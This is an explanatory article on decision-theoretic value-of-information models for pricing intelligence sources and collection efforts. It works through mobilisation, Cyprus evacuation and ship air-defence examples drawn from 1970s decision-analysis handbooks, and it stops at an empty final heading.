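# Value-of-information models for measuring the decision worth of intelligence

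## What does it mean for intelligence to be worth something to a decision?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by choosing after receiving a piece of information instead of choosing without it. Statisticians developed the calculation in the 1950s and 1960s, largely to work out how much testing or sampling was worth paying for before a practical decision. A government has a similar problem when it pays for intelligence, the information that its agencies collect and analyse to support choices about security. The same calculation can be used to value a single report, a source or a fleet of reconnaissance aircraft, and a 1977 Pentagon handbook aimed to use it that way. It is also a candidate standard for judging AI outputs whose correctness nobody can check.

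Agencies mostly judge their work in other ways. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) draws on three decades as a US counterintelligence analyst to describe three tests that intelligence organisations apply to a finished product. The tests are whether it met the standards of analytic tradecraft, whether its judgments were accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker.

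Tradecraft is the easiest to score. A group in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies, grades a random sample of products each year on criteria such as sourcing, logic and the expression of uncertainty. The graders normally leave out accuracy because it is hard to establish, so a well-argued product can score well and still be wrong.

Accuracy is hard to measure, starting with the question of what counts as right. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments, mostly of communist intentions, and classed 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". That tally was generous, since the committee had missed the Berlin Blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South altogether, and its reviewers admitted that some of the drafting was equivocal enough to leave a wide margin for error.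 An accurate warning can also look wrong afterwards. Riehle recounts that General Martin Herem, soon after taking command of the Estonian Defence Forces in 2018, reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job description. A warning looks like a false alarm if it leads to a mobilisation that deters the enemy, and it is also a failure if war comes without a warning.

The third test matters most if intelligence exists to support decisions, and Riehle thinks it can be the hardest to apply. He once wrote a product and, a few days later, saw an operation directly in line with it, but he never learned whether the two were connected. Passing the first two tests also does not guarantee passing the third. In October 1990 the US National Intelligence Council forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federation within a year and that severe communal conflict would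 follow. The estimate was well written and largely right, but it had little impact on US decisions.

Even with better feedback from readers, measuring a report's influence would not show whether it was beneficial. A report can push a decision-maker from a good choice to a bad one, and it would still pass a test of whether anybody acted on it. Value-of-information models, the formal version of the third test, compare the outcome the decision-maker can expect with the intelligence to the counterfactual, which is what would have followed without it. The difference is the intelligence's decision value.

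### The calculation

Suppose a defence minister must choose one action from a short list. The state is the fact she is unsure of, such as whether an attack is coming. The prior is the probability she gives each possible state before she receives a signal. A signal is anything she might receive that bears on the state, such as an agent's report, a satellite image or a formal warning. Its likelihood is the probability of receiving that signal if a given state is true, and it describes how good the source is. When the signal arrives, the minister uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior and the likelihood into a new probability, the posterior. Each pairing of an action with a state has a utility, a number for how good or bad the result would be, in money or any other single unit.

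Write x for the state, s for the signal, a for the action and U(a, x) for the utility. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

P(x | s) = P(s | x) P(x) / P(s)

and the value of information is

V = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ [ Σₓ P(x | s) U(a, x) ] − maxₐ [ Σₓ P(x) U(a, x) ]

The last term is the expected utility of the best action when the minister has only her prior. The first term is the expected utility of the best action given each possible signal, averaged across signals and weighted by their probabilities. V is an expected value because it is calculated before anyone has seen a signal. It can differ greatly from a report's realised value, which is what that report turns out to have been worth after the event.

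A signal that always reveals the state has the value of perfect information:

V* = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ U(a, x) − maxₐ [ Σₓ P(x) U(a, x) ]

With perfect information, the minister picks the best action for each state, because she will know which state she is in. No real source can be worth more than V*, the value of perfect information, in the same decision, so V* is a useful first check. If it is less than the cost of a proposed satellite, there is no need to estimate how good the satellite's pictures would be.

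Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) gave this approach its standard form in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. They distinguished terminal analysis, which means choosing an action once an experiment's result is known, from "preposterior" analysis, which values an experiment before it is run by working out the best response to each possible result. In intelligence, the source takes the place of the experiment. Whether to mobilise is the primary decision, and whether to pay for the source is the earlier information decision. In his 1966 article *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard described perfect information as the service of a clairvoyant and asked what one should pay for it. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the article in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

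V is the most worth paying for a source only if the source's cost and the stakes of the primary decision can be measured in the same unit and added. Raiffa and Schlaifer state this condition and argue that the unit need not be money. A clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug, for example, might use patients cured to measure both the outcome of that choice and the cost of further trials on patients. They also acknowledge that the formal analysis starts only after the decision-maker has used intuition to pick the few actions worth comparing.

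### A decision about mobilising

Let the probability of an attack be 0.10. Mobilising costs 2 and prevents the loss of 30 that an attack would otherwise cause. The units could be billions of dollars, and utility is minus the cost.

Without intelligence, the minister mobilises, because the certain cost of 2 is less than the expected loss of 0.10 × 30 = 3 from not mobilising. She should mobilise whenever the probability of attack is above 2/30, or about 6.7%, and the prior of 10% is above that threshold.

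With perfect information she would mobilise only when an attack was coming, at an expected cost of 0.10 × 2 = 0.2, so perfect information is worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. We can also get this figure from what Raiffa and Schlaifer call opportunity loss, the shortfall between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded had the state been known. Mobilising is the wrong choice nine times in ten and wastes 2 each time, so perfect information would remove an expected opportunity loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

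Now take a real source that warns of 80% of attacks (its hit rate) and also warns on 10% of the occasions when no attack is coming (its false-alarm rate). The probability of a warning is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, and the probability of attack after a warning is 0.08/0.17, or 47%. Without a warning, the probability of attack is 0.02/0.83, or 2.4%. Only the first figure is above the 6.7% threshold, so the minister mobilises after a warning and otherwise stands down.

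| What happens | Probability | Cost without the source | Cost with the source | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, after a warning | 0.08 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack, after silence | 0.02 | 2 | 30 | −28 |
| No attack, after a warning | 0.09 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No attack, after silence | 0.81 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The expected saving is 0.81 × 2 − 0.02 × 28 = 1.06, and that is the value of the source.

In the table, the warnings add no value because the minister would have mobilised without them. All the benefit comes from the silences, which spare her many pointless mobilisations but leave her unprepared one time in fifty. Measuring the source's influence by counting the warnings that led to action would therefore credit the reports that changed nothing. On the day of a miss, the source has a realised value of −28, although buying it was a good decision at any price below 1.06.

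A weaker source, with a hit rate of 0.4 and the same false-alarm rate of 0.1, still carries information. A warning from it raises the probability of attack from 10% to 31%, and silence lowers it to 6.9%, which is just above the threshold for mobilising. The minister therefore mobilises either way, so the source is worth 0. If she stood down when the source was silent, her expected cost would be 0.13 × 2 + 0.06 × 30 = 2.06, slightly more than the 2 she would expect without the source.

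The weak source is worth 0 rather than −0.06 because she can ignore it. For the same reason, V is never negative for a decision-maker who updates correctly and acts on the result. This is guaranteed only if she can assign definite probabilities. When the probabilities are ambiguous, the value of information may be negative, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to the ambiguity (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025). Intelligence problems often look more like the ambiguous case.

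If a source's hit rate h is at least as high as its false-alarm rate f, its value in this decision is 2.8h − 1.8f − 1, or 0 if that is negative. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a source is worth nothing until its hit rate passes about 0.42. After that, each additional percentage point in the hit rate adds 0.028 to its value. An agency that improves a poor source in small steps may therefore see no return on the early ones.

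### Accuracy and value

A source that reports "no attack" every day is right 90% of the time but worth nothing, because it gives the same report whatever the state, so the posterior equals the prior. The source worth 1.06 ranks lower on accuracy because it is right only 89% of the time, either warning of a real attack (0.08) or staying silent on a quiet day (0.81).

It would harm a minister who obeyed it because of its record, since she would stop mobilising and her expected cost would rise from 2 to 3.

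A third kind of source widens the gap between accuracy and value. Suppose it catches every attack but raises a false alarm on 30% of quiet days. It is right only 73% of the time, yet the formula above puts its value at 1.26, more than that of the source that is right 89% of the time. Accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm as one error each, which suits a decision in which the two cost the same. In this decision, a miss costs 28 more than the right choice would have, while a false alarm costs 2 more, a ratio of fourteen to one.

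Hit rates and false-alarm rates are basic measures in signal detection theory, which studies how observers pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates how well analysts understand a situation from the decision rule they follow in judging it. Gary McClelland's chapter in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) applies this distinction to the attacks of September 2001 and to the estimates of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The distinction also matters for the value of intelligence, because analysts who lower their threshold for issuing a warning will catch more attacks and raise more false alarms without having learned anything new. Whether they should lower it depends on how much missed attacks and false alarms would each harm the person who receives the warning.

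### The same source in different decisions

Nothing so far has given the value of a source as such. Change the minister's problem and leave the sources alone, and the figures move a long way:

| Prior probability of attack | Cost of mobilising | Best choice without intelligence | Perfect information | Hits 0.8, false alarms 0.1 | Hits 0.4, false alarms 0.1 | Hits 1.0, false alarms 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
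| 0.10 | 2 | Mobilise | 1.80 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 0.10 | 4 | Stand down | 2.60 | 1.72 | 0.68 | 1.52 |
| 0.50 | 2 | Mobilise | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 20 | Stand down | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the cost of mobilising gives the weak source a value of 0.68, because the minister now stands down by default and a warning from that source is enough to change her mind. When the prior chance of attack is 50%, the 0.8 source becomes worthless, because the chance of attack is still 18% when it gives no warning, and she mobilises regardless. When mobilising costs 20, none of the three sources can give a warning strong enough to justify it. The likelihoods are the same in every row, so a signal's value also depends on the decision and the decision-maker's prior.

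One source can sometimes be better than another without reference to a decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) took up a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman under which one experiment is more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, every pattern of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell connected this to what he called sufficiency. One experiment is sufficient for another if its results, after some random scrambling, reproduce the other's. The 0.8 source is sufficient for the 0.4 source in this sense. Randomly discarding about half of its warnings and turning about 6% of its silences into warnings gives a hit rate of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Anyone who has the better source could therefore produce the worse one, so the better source cannot be worth less in any decision, and it is not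 worth less in any row of the table.

With two states and two possible signals, Blackwell's test compares the posteriors that each source produces from even odds. One source is more informative than another if its two posteriors enclose the other's. The 0.8 source moves the probability of attack to 89% or 18%, and the 0.4 source moves it to 80% or 40%, so the 0.8 source is more informative. The source that never misses moves it to 77% or 0%. This range overlaps the 0.8 source's range, but neither encloses the other, so these two sources have no general ranking. In the table, the source that never misses is worth more than the 0.8 source when mobilising costs 2 and less when it costs 4.

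Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, returned to the two-state case and showed that the various ways of comparing experiments all agree there and can be stated in terms of the two kinds of error, here the miss and the false alarm. Unconditional rankings are harder to obtain with three or more states. In one three-state example from the 1951 paper, an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can destroy the ranking. Most real pairs of intelligence sources probably cannot be ranked unconditionally, because they report on many things with different strengths, so anyone who wants to know which source is better has to specify the decision it will be used for.

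The CIA faced this problem in its own planning. *A Value for Information*, Oldham's declassified article on intelligence about strategic forces, asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or of Soviet anti-missile interceptors. The answer would affect which collection systems to procure. The question can be answered only once someone specifies the decision that the number would inform, such as how many missiles to build or where to aim them.

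The Yugoslavia estimate judged that the United States and its allies could do little to hold the country together. If that was correct, even a perfect forecast was worth nothing to the decision about how to preserve Yugoslavia, because no available action would have done better even if officials had known what would happen. The forecast might still have had value for other decisions, such as those about refugees or peacekeepers. But Riehle also relays a finding by Gregory Treverton and Renanah Miles that two senior officials, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, considered themselves experts on the country and were reluctant to accept the estimate's conclusions. The formula doesn't account for this reluctance. It calculates the value of a signal to someone who revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action open to her, so it gives an upper limit on the signal's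 value to a real official with the same prior and the same stakes.

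## How is the price of a collection effort calculated?

The minister's problem had two states and one source at a time. Real commanders often face more states and have several sources at once, and those sources may detect only indirect signs of what the commanders want to know. Barclay, Brown, Kelly and colleagues (1977) work through such a case in full in *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, with enough numbers for readers to redo the calculations. They wrote the handbook at Decisions and Designs, a Virginia consulting firm, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency.

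In this case, fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots looks possible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have told the commander of US forces in Europe to prepare to evacuate US civilians at three hours' notice. An evacuation order could cover Cyprus alone or Cyprus, Greece and Turkey together. The commander must decide how ready to be (the primary decision) and whether to raise intelligence collection above its present level, to a medium or high effort (the information decision).

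This was a planning exercise about a real place. Kelly and Peterson (1975) list it among the firm's projects in *Decision Theory Research*. They also cite a classified appraisal, done for the Defense Intelligence Agency, of the chance of fighting on Cyprus between November 1972 and April 1973, so the analysis seems to predate the Turkish invasion of 1974.

### What the commander stands to lose

High readiness means suspending training, flying in extra transport aircraft from the United States and positioning rescue forces. It costs $950,000 to reach and $310,000 a day to hold. Medium readiness means putting four transport aircraft and one forward base on alert and preparing one evacuation base. It costs about $10,000 to reach and $3,350 a day to hold. Low readiness consists of orders and costs nothing.

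Those sums are small compared with the cost of being caught unprepared. The table shows the total cost of each posture in each situation, in millions of dollars, with the prior for each situation in the heading. The last column, recalculated from the others, weights the costs by the priors.

| Readiness | Major evacuation (5%) | Cyprus only (55%) | No evacuation (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
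| High | 176.87 | 5.48 | 4.89 | 13.81 |
| Medium | 233.50 | 2.28 | 0.06 | 12.95 |
| Low | 261.06 | 3.13 | 0 | 14.77 |

The figures include judgments about things that have no market price, such as the danger to civilians waiting for a flight, so giving them to two decimal places makes them look much more precise than they are.

With no intelligence, the commander should choose medium readiness, at an expected cost of 12.95. High readiness would save him 56.6 in a major evacuation, but it would cost an extra 3.2 if only Cyprus had to be evacuated and an extra 4.8 if nobody did. At a 5% chance of a major evacuation, the expected saving is 2.83 and the expected extra cost is 3.69. These are close enough that intelligence could change his choice. If the other two situations kept their relative odds, a 6.4% chance of a major evacuation would be enough to justify high readiness.

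### From the situation to the report

No collector can observe an evacuation order that the Joint Chiefs have not yet issued. What collectors can observe is activity, such as fleet movements, military leave, radio broadcasts and travel restrictions. The likelihoods therefore come in two stages. The first runs from the situation to the level of activity, and more collection does nothing to change it:

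| Level of activity | If major evacuation | If Cyprus only | If no evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Medium | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 2% | 10% | 50% |

The other stage links the level of activity to the report the commander receives, and extra spending makes this report more accurate. When activity is high, it is reported as high 81% of the time with the existing effort, 86% with a medium effort and 90% with a high effort. With the existing effort, activity is also reported as high 19% of the time when it is medium and 2% of the time when it is low.

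To get from the situation to the report, one multiplies along each route and adds up the routes. For the existing effort, the chance of a "high" report ahead of a major evacuation is

0.80 × 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.19 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.683

The same sum gives 0.545 for a Cyprus-only evacuation and 0.167 for no evacuation. Bayes' rule combines these with the priors. A "high" report should arrive about 40% of the time, and it raises the chance of a major evacuation from 5% to 8.5%.

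Barclay and colleagues set up the likelihoods this way because experts find it easier to judge what they would see if an evacuation were coming than how likely an evacuation is, given what they have seen.

### Folding back the tree

The whole problem can be drawn as a decision tree, a diagram that branches from left to right in the order the commander acts and learns things. He picks a level of collection, receives a report, picks a posture, and then finds out which situation he is in. Each of these four steps has three branches, so the tree has 81 endpoints, each with a cost.

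The analyst solves the tree by working backwards from those endpoints, which decision analysts call folding back. Where the branch depends on chance, the analyst replaces the branches with their average cost, weighted by probability. Where the commander chooses, the analyst keeps the branch with the lowest cost and crosses out the rest.

With the existing effort, high readiness has an expected cost of 19.98 after a "high" report and medium readiness has one of 21.61, so the commander moves to high. After a "medium" or "low" report, medium readiness has the lowest expected cost, at 9.65 and 4.61 respectively. Weighting the lowest expected cost for each report by how often that report arrives gives an overall expected cost of 12.30, compared with 12.95 without reports.

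Repeating this for each level of collection gives the following results, in millions of dollars. The handbook's figures appear beside figures recalculated without intermediate rounding. The expected costs exclude the cost of collection.

| Intelligence | Expected cost, handbook | Expected cost, recalculated | Gain over existing effort, recalculated | Extra cost of collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
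| None | 13.0 | 12.95 | | |
| Existing effort | 12.26 | 12.30 | | |
| Medium effort | 12.25 | 12.23 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| High effort | 12.16 | 12.19 | 0.12 | 1.47 |
| Perfect report on activity | 11.98 | 11.94 | 0.37 | |
| Clairvoyance | 10.10 | 10.10 | 2.20 | |

A medium effort costs about six times what it is worth to this decision, and a high effort more than twelve times, so the commander should buy neither. This comparison doesn't show whether the existing effort is worth its cost, because Barclay and colleagues treat that cost as zero and ask only whether to add to the effort. The existing effort saves about 0.65 here, so anyone proposing to cut it would need to know whether it costs more than that and what other decisions it serves.

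A high effort would not be worth its cost even if the prior probability of a major evacuation doubled from 5% to 10%. If the other two situations kept their relative odds, the gain from a high effort would rise to about 0.25, only a sixth of its cost.

### Why a perfect report is worth so little

A perfect report on activity would be worth 0.37 more than the existing effort, while knowing the situation itself would be worth 2.20 more. The gap comes from the first stage of the likelihoods, which links the situation to activity and which no collector can improve. High activity precedes 80% of major evacuations but also 60% of Cyprus-only evacuations, which are eleven times as likely to begin with. Even if the commander knew for certain that activity was high, the chance of a major evacuation would be just under 10%.

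He would still be right to go to high readiness on that news, but he would do so 41% of the time, and nine times out of ten it would prove unnecessary. A perfect activity report is worth 1.84 less than clairvoyance, and this unnecessary readiness accounts for 1.25 of the difference. Nearly all the rest comes from the one in five major evacuations that happen without high activity beforehand.

Almost all of a clairvoyant's value to the commander would come from revealing whether the evacuation will be major. A source that revealed only this would be worth 2.18 more than the existing effort. Activity is a poor indicator of whether the evacuation will be major. A "high" report from the existing effort is 1.25 times as likely before a major evacuation as before a Cyprus-only one, and observing activity perfectly would raise that ratio only to 1.33.

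The extra money would also help distinguish medium from low activity, but that would be worth nothing to the commander. He adopts medium readiness after a report of either "medium" or "low", and low readiness is never his best choice after any report.

Kelly and Peterson observe that, for intelligence requirements generally, decision-makers often fail to realise how little separates the information they have from perfect information. That is about right for activity around Cyprus but wrong for the situation itself. More than $2 million of value was still available there, though not to a collector who could only count ships.

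### Checking the handbook's arithmetic

The handbook contains two slips, and neither changes the verdict.

Barclay and colleagues put the cost of a high collection effort at 0.97 if there is a major evacuation, 1.26 if the evacuation is from Cyprus only and 1.83 if there is none, because collection runs longest when nothing happens. Weighting these costs by the prior probabilities gives an expected cost of 1.47, and the same calculation for a medium effort gives 0.44. Their summary table lists 1.38 and 0.43 instead. They got those figures by subtracting the expected cost of carrying on as before from the total expected cost with the extra effort, including collection. The figures are therefore already net of the benefit, but they list them as costs and subtract the benefit again, which makes both efforts look slightly less wasteful than they are.

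The other error is in the price of a perfect report on activity. The text gives $320,000, but the two expected costs it compares, 12.26 and 11.98, differ by $280,000, the figure in the table. Kelly and Peterson, summarising the analysis two years earlier, had put the maximum price at $360,000. The unrounded calculation gives about $365,000, so the earliest published figure may be the best, and rounding in a reworked example may have distorted the later ones.

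A medium effort costs $440,000, which is well above the value of a perfect report if that value is $280,000, but only about $75,000 above it if the value is $365,000. At the higher value, a slightly cheaper collection plan could not have been rejected without a full analysis.

Correct arithmetic would not prove that a commander who followed it did better than one who trusted his instincts. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, a review from the same firm, concede that nobody could tell whether such aids had improved actual decisions, or by how much. One reason they give is that most decisions important enough to deserve the analysis happen only once.

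### Upper bounds as a shortcut

Four variables with three values each give 81 endpoints. Six such variables give 729, and four variables with ten values each give 10,000. Barclay and colleagues warn that realistic problems soon become unmanageable, and value-of-information problems are especially prone to this because every possible report needs its own copy of the primary decision.

Their remedy is to start with the value of perfect information, which is the most any source can be worth. Calculating it takes a much smaller decision tree, because a commander who has received perfect information has no uncertainty left to average over.

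In the Cyprus case, this bound is too loose to rule out either option, because clairvoyance is worth about 2.2 more than the existing effort and the more expensive option costs 1.47. The perfect report on activity gives a tighter bound because it assumes perfect information only about what the collectors can see. It is worth less than either option costs, so neither is worth buying. This takes one small tree to show, whereas a full analysis needs a branch for each effort. An analyst who wants a quick upper bound should therefore value a perfect report from the source in question. Clairvoyance, the usual textbook comparison, is too generous for a source that sees only symptoms.

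Kelly and Peterson mention work with the Stanford Research Institute on generating decision trees by computer from influence diagrams, which map the variables that bear on a decision and how they depend on each other. Such a program saves the analyst from laying out 10,000 branches by hand, but someone still has to supply the probabilities and costs.

The calculation also requires a known primary decision. When agencies buy collection systems for decisions they can't yet identify, Barclay and colleagues instead use "value diagrams", which score sources by the importance of their subjects.

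### A ship and an unidentified aircraft

The handbook's other long case is a dialogue between a naval commander and a consultant. An enemy aircraft has bombed one of the commander's ships, which did not shoot because the aircraft might have been a friendly one in trouble. The commander wants to know whether the captain was right to hold fire and what better information would have been worth.

The consultant first has the commander price the outcomes in "equivalent dollars", covering lives, equipment, morale and politics. An American pilot counts as $1 million, and the 25 sailors a bomb would probably kill count as $5.9 million. The commander treats politics as twice as important as lives, so being bombed without having fired a shot is valued at −$28.8 million, of which −$17 million is political.

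The commander also estimates a 70% chance of destroying an aircraft he fires at. Averaged over hits and misses, firing is worth −8.0 million if the aircraft is a friend and +2.2 million if it is an enemy. Holding fire is worth 0 for a friend and −11.7 million for an enemy. The commander should therefore fire if the chance that the aircraft is an enemy exceeds about 37%. He put that chance at 15% that far from the usual bombardment area, so on that figure alone the captain was right to hold his fire.

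Suppose he then hears that enemy aircraft have taken off nearby. He thinks he is four times as likely to get this tip-off if the approaching aircraft is hostile as if it is not, so the chance that it is hostile rises to 41%. He should now fire, which has an expected value of −3.8.

The consultant then offers him a signal from IFF ("identification, friend or foe"), equipment that sends a coded query and listens for the correct reply. A friendly aircraft replies 75% of the time, because some sets are damaged or left off by mistake. An enemy fakes the reply 1% of the time. If the aircraft replies, the chance that it is an enemy drops to 1% and the ship holds its fire. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 73% and the ship shoots. The expected value with the signal is about −0.4, so the signal is worth $3.4 million. That is most of the roughly $4.7 million that perfect identification would be worth.

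The consultant adds that $3.4 million is the value in this one situation, and that a navy pricing the equipment would have to consider others. By the handbook's numbers, the same signal is worth only about $0.36 million with no tip-off and the chance of an enemy still at 15%. The ship would be holding its fire anyway, and silence from the aircraft would raise the chance of an enemy only just above the commander's threshold for shooting. By the commander's estimates, a tip-off would precede only about 7% of such approaches. Averaged over approaches with and without a tip-off, the signal is worth roughly $0.29 million per approach.

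The price also depends on the weight given to politics, a judgment the commander himself called fuzzy. When the consultant cuts that weight to a quarter, the threshold for firing moves only from 37% to 34%, and he concludes that the weight need not be very accurate. That is fair for the decision to fire, but setting the price requires a more accurate weight, because the same change cuts the value of the signal after a tip-off from $3.4 million to about $2 million.

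### Information or weapons?

Near the end of the dialogue, the consultant applies the same method to the ship's weapons. He sets the chance that the target is an enemy at 87%, the probability after a tip-off, no IFF reply and no sighting from the lookouts. He then raises the chance of destroying the target from zero to 100%. The expected value of firing rises from −$5.9 million to +$3.7 million, so the improvement is worth $9.6 million.

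Put next to $3.4 million for the signal, that looks like a case for buying weapons. The comparison isn't like for like, though. The signal's price assumes a 41% chance of an enemy, and the weapon's price assumes 87%. Recalculating both from the handbook's inputs at the same probabilities gives a different picture, in millions of dollars:

| Chance of an enemy | IFF signal | Kill chance from 0 to 100% | Kill chance from 70% to 100% |
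|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 41% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 87% | 0.7 | 9.7 | 2.9 |

At 41%, the signal is worth more than three times as much as turning a useless weapon into a perfect one. At 87%, the weapon improvement is worth far more than the signal. The last column shows a more realistic upgrade, since the ship's weapons already hit 70% of the time, and it follows the same pattern. At 15%, a better weapon adds nothing because the commander won't fire it. Information is worth most when the commander is close to changing his mind, and firepower is worth most when he is nearly sure the target is hostile.

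The commander suggests drawing trade-off curves to show how much extra accuracy in his weapons would match, say, a positive IFF reply. The consultant likes the idea but points out that a buyer pays for the equipment before he knows what it will report, so he has to average its price over every reply it might give. A navy dividing money between sensors and missiles would then have to average again over the mix of encounters it expects its ships to have.

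## What data does the calculation need, and can anyone supply it?

The calculation needs a decision that the source informs, a list of options and states, and their priors, likelihoods and utilities. In the handbook's dialogue about the ship, one naval commander supplies nearly all of this. In a large government, the knowledge is scattered among people who may never meet, and some of it is missing altogether.

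### Options, states and priors

Policymakers know the options and intelligence analysts know the possible states of the world, so the two groups have to talk to each other. Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *First Quarterly Technical Report, Quarter Ended 31 January 1973*, found that in Washington they often didn't. Most intelligence estimates described one expected course of events and did not show how any policy under consideration would change it. Kelly and Peterson blamed a misreading of the rule that intelligence should stay independent of policy. Many officials thought it meant that the two groups should not communicate, whereas Kelly and Peterson understood it as a warning to analysts not to confuse what is likely with what is desirable.

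Analysts can estimate the chance of an outcome under each policy once they know the options. Kelly and Peterson had some analysts do this for a treaty negotiation under three different US policies, a task they did not normally perform. The most aggressive policy made a treaty most likely, but it also contained the most concessions, so it had the highest chance of producing the least desirable treaty.

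Analysts can easily supply priors, but these are harder to trust. The same report describes an experiment in which 70 student analysts answered questions with known answers, such as how long Tito had led Yugoslavia. In one method, they split the range of possible answers into three intervals they considered equally likely. A third of the true answers should have fallen in the middle interval, but only about a quarter did. In another method, the middle interval should have held about 75% of the true answers but held only about 40%. The students were overconfident with both methods, and the size of the error depended heavily on how the experimenters asked the question.

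*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) reported that 91.9% of the intelligence analysts gave probabilities for competing hypotheses that did not add up to one. For 67.7% of them, the total was too high. A modeller cannot put these numbers straight into a decision tree, where the probabilities at each chance point must add up to one. She can rescale them, but then she is using probabilities that no analyst gave.

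A poor prior does no harm if a better one would have given the same answer. In the Cyprus case, more collection was still not justified when the assumed chance of a major evacuation was doubled.

### Utilities

Only the decision-maker, or someone who can speak for her, can supply the utilities. Kelly and Peterson say that senior officials seldom do because they have too little time and because it can be politically awkward to state how much money or national prestige they would trade for lives.

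In one case a staff officer tried to do it on a policymaker's behalf. The choice was between an old reconnaissance plane and a new one for flights over a country that the report leaves unnamed. The new plane was better in every respect except political risk, and senior officials had already rejected it twice. The officer scored the political outcomes on a scale from 0, for no change, to −100, for the loss of the old plane. He gave −30 to a violent reaction to the new plane and −10 to a failed attempt to shoot down the old one. Intelligence analysts put the chance of such an attempt at 20%, its chance of success at 90%, and the chance of a violent reaction to the new plane at 10%. (Kelly and Peterson disguised the real figures for security reasons.) The expected political utilities were

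Old plane: 0.2 × (0.9 × −100 + 0.1 × −10) = −18.2

New plane: 0.1 × −30 = −3

This result holds even if the estimates are off by a lot. The old plane is the better choice only if a violent reaction to the new one scores below −182, which is nearly twice as bad as losing the old plane, or if the probability of that reaction exceeds about 60%. Analysts in other agencies broadly agreed with the officer's numbers.

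The policymaker rejected the political analysis anyway, arguing that nobody could reduce such a complex factor to numbers. He kept the old plane because introducing the new one might be politically unacceptable, and he refused to discuss what would follow if the old one were shot down. He may have thought a reaction to the new plane would be bad enough or likely enough to justify keeping the old one. The officer had produced a full set of utilities, but they were not those of the policymaker, who had to make the choice.

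### Decisions that nobody can name yet

Agencies buy satellites and aircraft years before anyone knows which decisions they will serve. Kelly and Peterson, in a progress report of May 1974, say that intelligence bears on hundreds of decisions at many levels of government and that no one can know them all in advance. Sometimes even current decisions are unclear. A participant at one of their workshops described having to go back to the National Security Council staff to ask why they wanted information on Laos and what decisions, if any, they planned to make with it.

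Preposterior analysis, Raiffa and Schlaifer's way of valuing a source in advance, has difficulty with future decisions even when somebody can list them. It assumes that once a given report arrives, the decision-maker is certain to take whichever action the model ranks highest. That is reasonable only if the model includes everything that will shape her view by then, and Kelly and Peterson think it rarely does. She will have seen other reports in the meantime, and she may have changed her mind about what she wants.

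Leaving out relevant decisions usually makes a source look less valuable than it is. It also undermines the shortcut of calculating the value of perfect information first, because that value may then be too low to be an upper limit on what a real source could be worth. Adding the missing decisions enlarges a decision tree that is often unmanageable already.

Most of the remedies in the 1974 report make the tree smaller. "Staging" replaces everything that has happened so far with a single summary variable, and in one example it cuts the number of endpoints from 1,728 to 18. This works only if later events depend on the past through that summary alone. Another remedy, from Ronald Howard, approximates the value of the outcome with a Taylor series, which requires far fewer judgments but still needs a complete list of the variables.

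The firm's researchers later added a method that builds the tree as it goes. In *Step-through simulation*, Ulvila and Brown (1978) run a scenario forward one trial at a time and ask the experts only for the judgments that trial needs. This saves effort when there are few trials, but a few trials can easily miss the event that matters. If the trials draw branches according to their probabilities, 20 trials have a 36% chance of never reaching an event with a 5% probability, such as a major evacuation in the Cyprus case.

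None of these methods helps with a decision that nobody has thought of. For that, Kelly and Peterson suggest treating later acts as uncertain events. The analyst stops assuming that the decision-maker will choose the best action and instead estimates how likely she is to take each one. The expected utility of having the source becomes

Σₛ P(s) Σₐ P(a | s) Σₓ P(x | s, a) U(a, x)

where P(a | s) is the chance that she takes action a after receiving signal s. The probability of the state now depends on her action as well as on the signal. If she mobilises after a reassuring report, for example, she may have heard something that is not in the model. Preposterior analysis is the special case in which every P(a | s) is 0 or 1. *Heresy in Decision Analysis*, a journal article of 1978, makes this point and argues that failed attempts at preposterior modelling had critically flawed much of the practice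 of decision analysis.

The minister's problem shows how much this can matter. The source with a hit rate of 0.8 was worth 1.06, on the assumption that she always followed it. Suppose instead that she stands down after silence with probability q and after a warning with probability r, for reasons unrelated to whether an attack is coming. If she would still mobilise without the source, its value is

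V = 1.06q − 2.06r

With q at 0.7 and r at 0.1, the source is worth 0.54, about half the original figure. If r rises above 0.36 and q stays at 0.7, the minister would be better off without the source. The earlier guarantee against a negative value does not apply to someone who acts this way.

This approach requires someone to guess how officials will behave in situations that nobody can picture clearly. Kelly and Peterson expect such guesses to be inaccurate and recommend the method only where the future decisions are too hard to spell out. The method also assigns a lower value to a good source if its readers are likely to ignore it. The lower value is right for someone deciding whether to buy the source, but it could hide the fact that the readers are the real problem.

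### Pricing intelligence on a missile that did not exist

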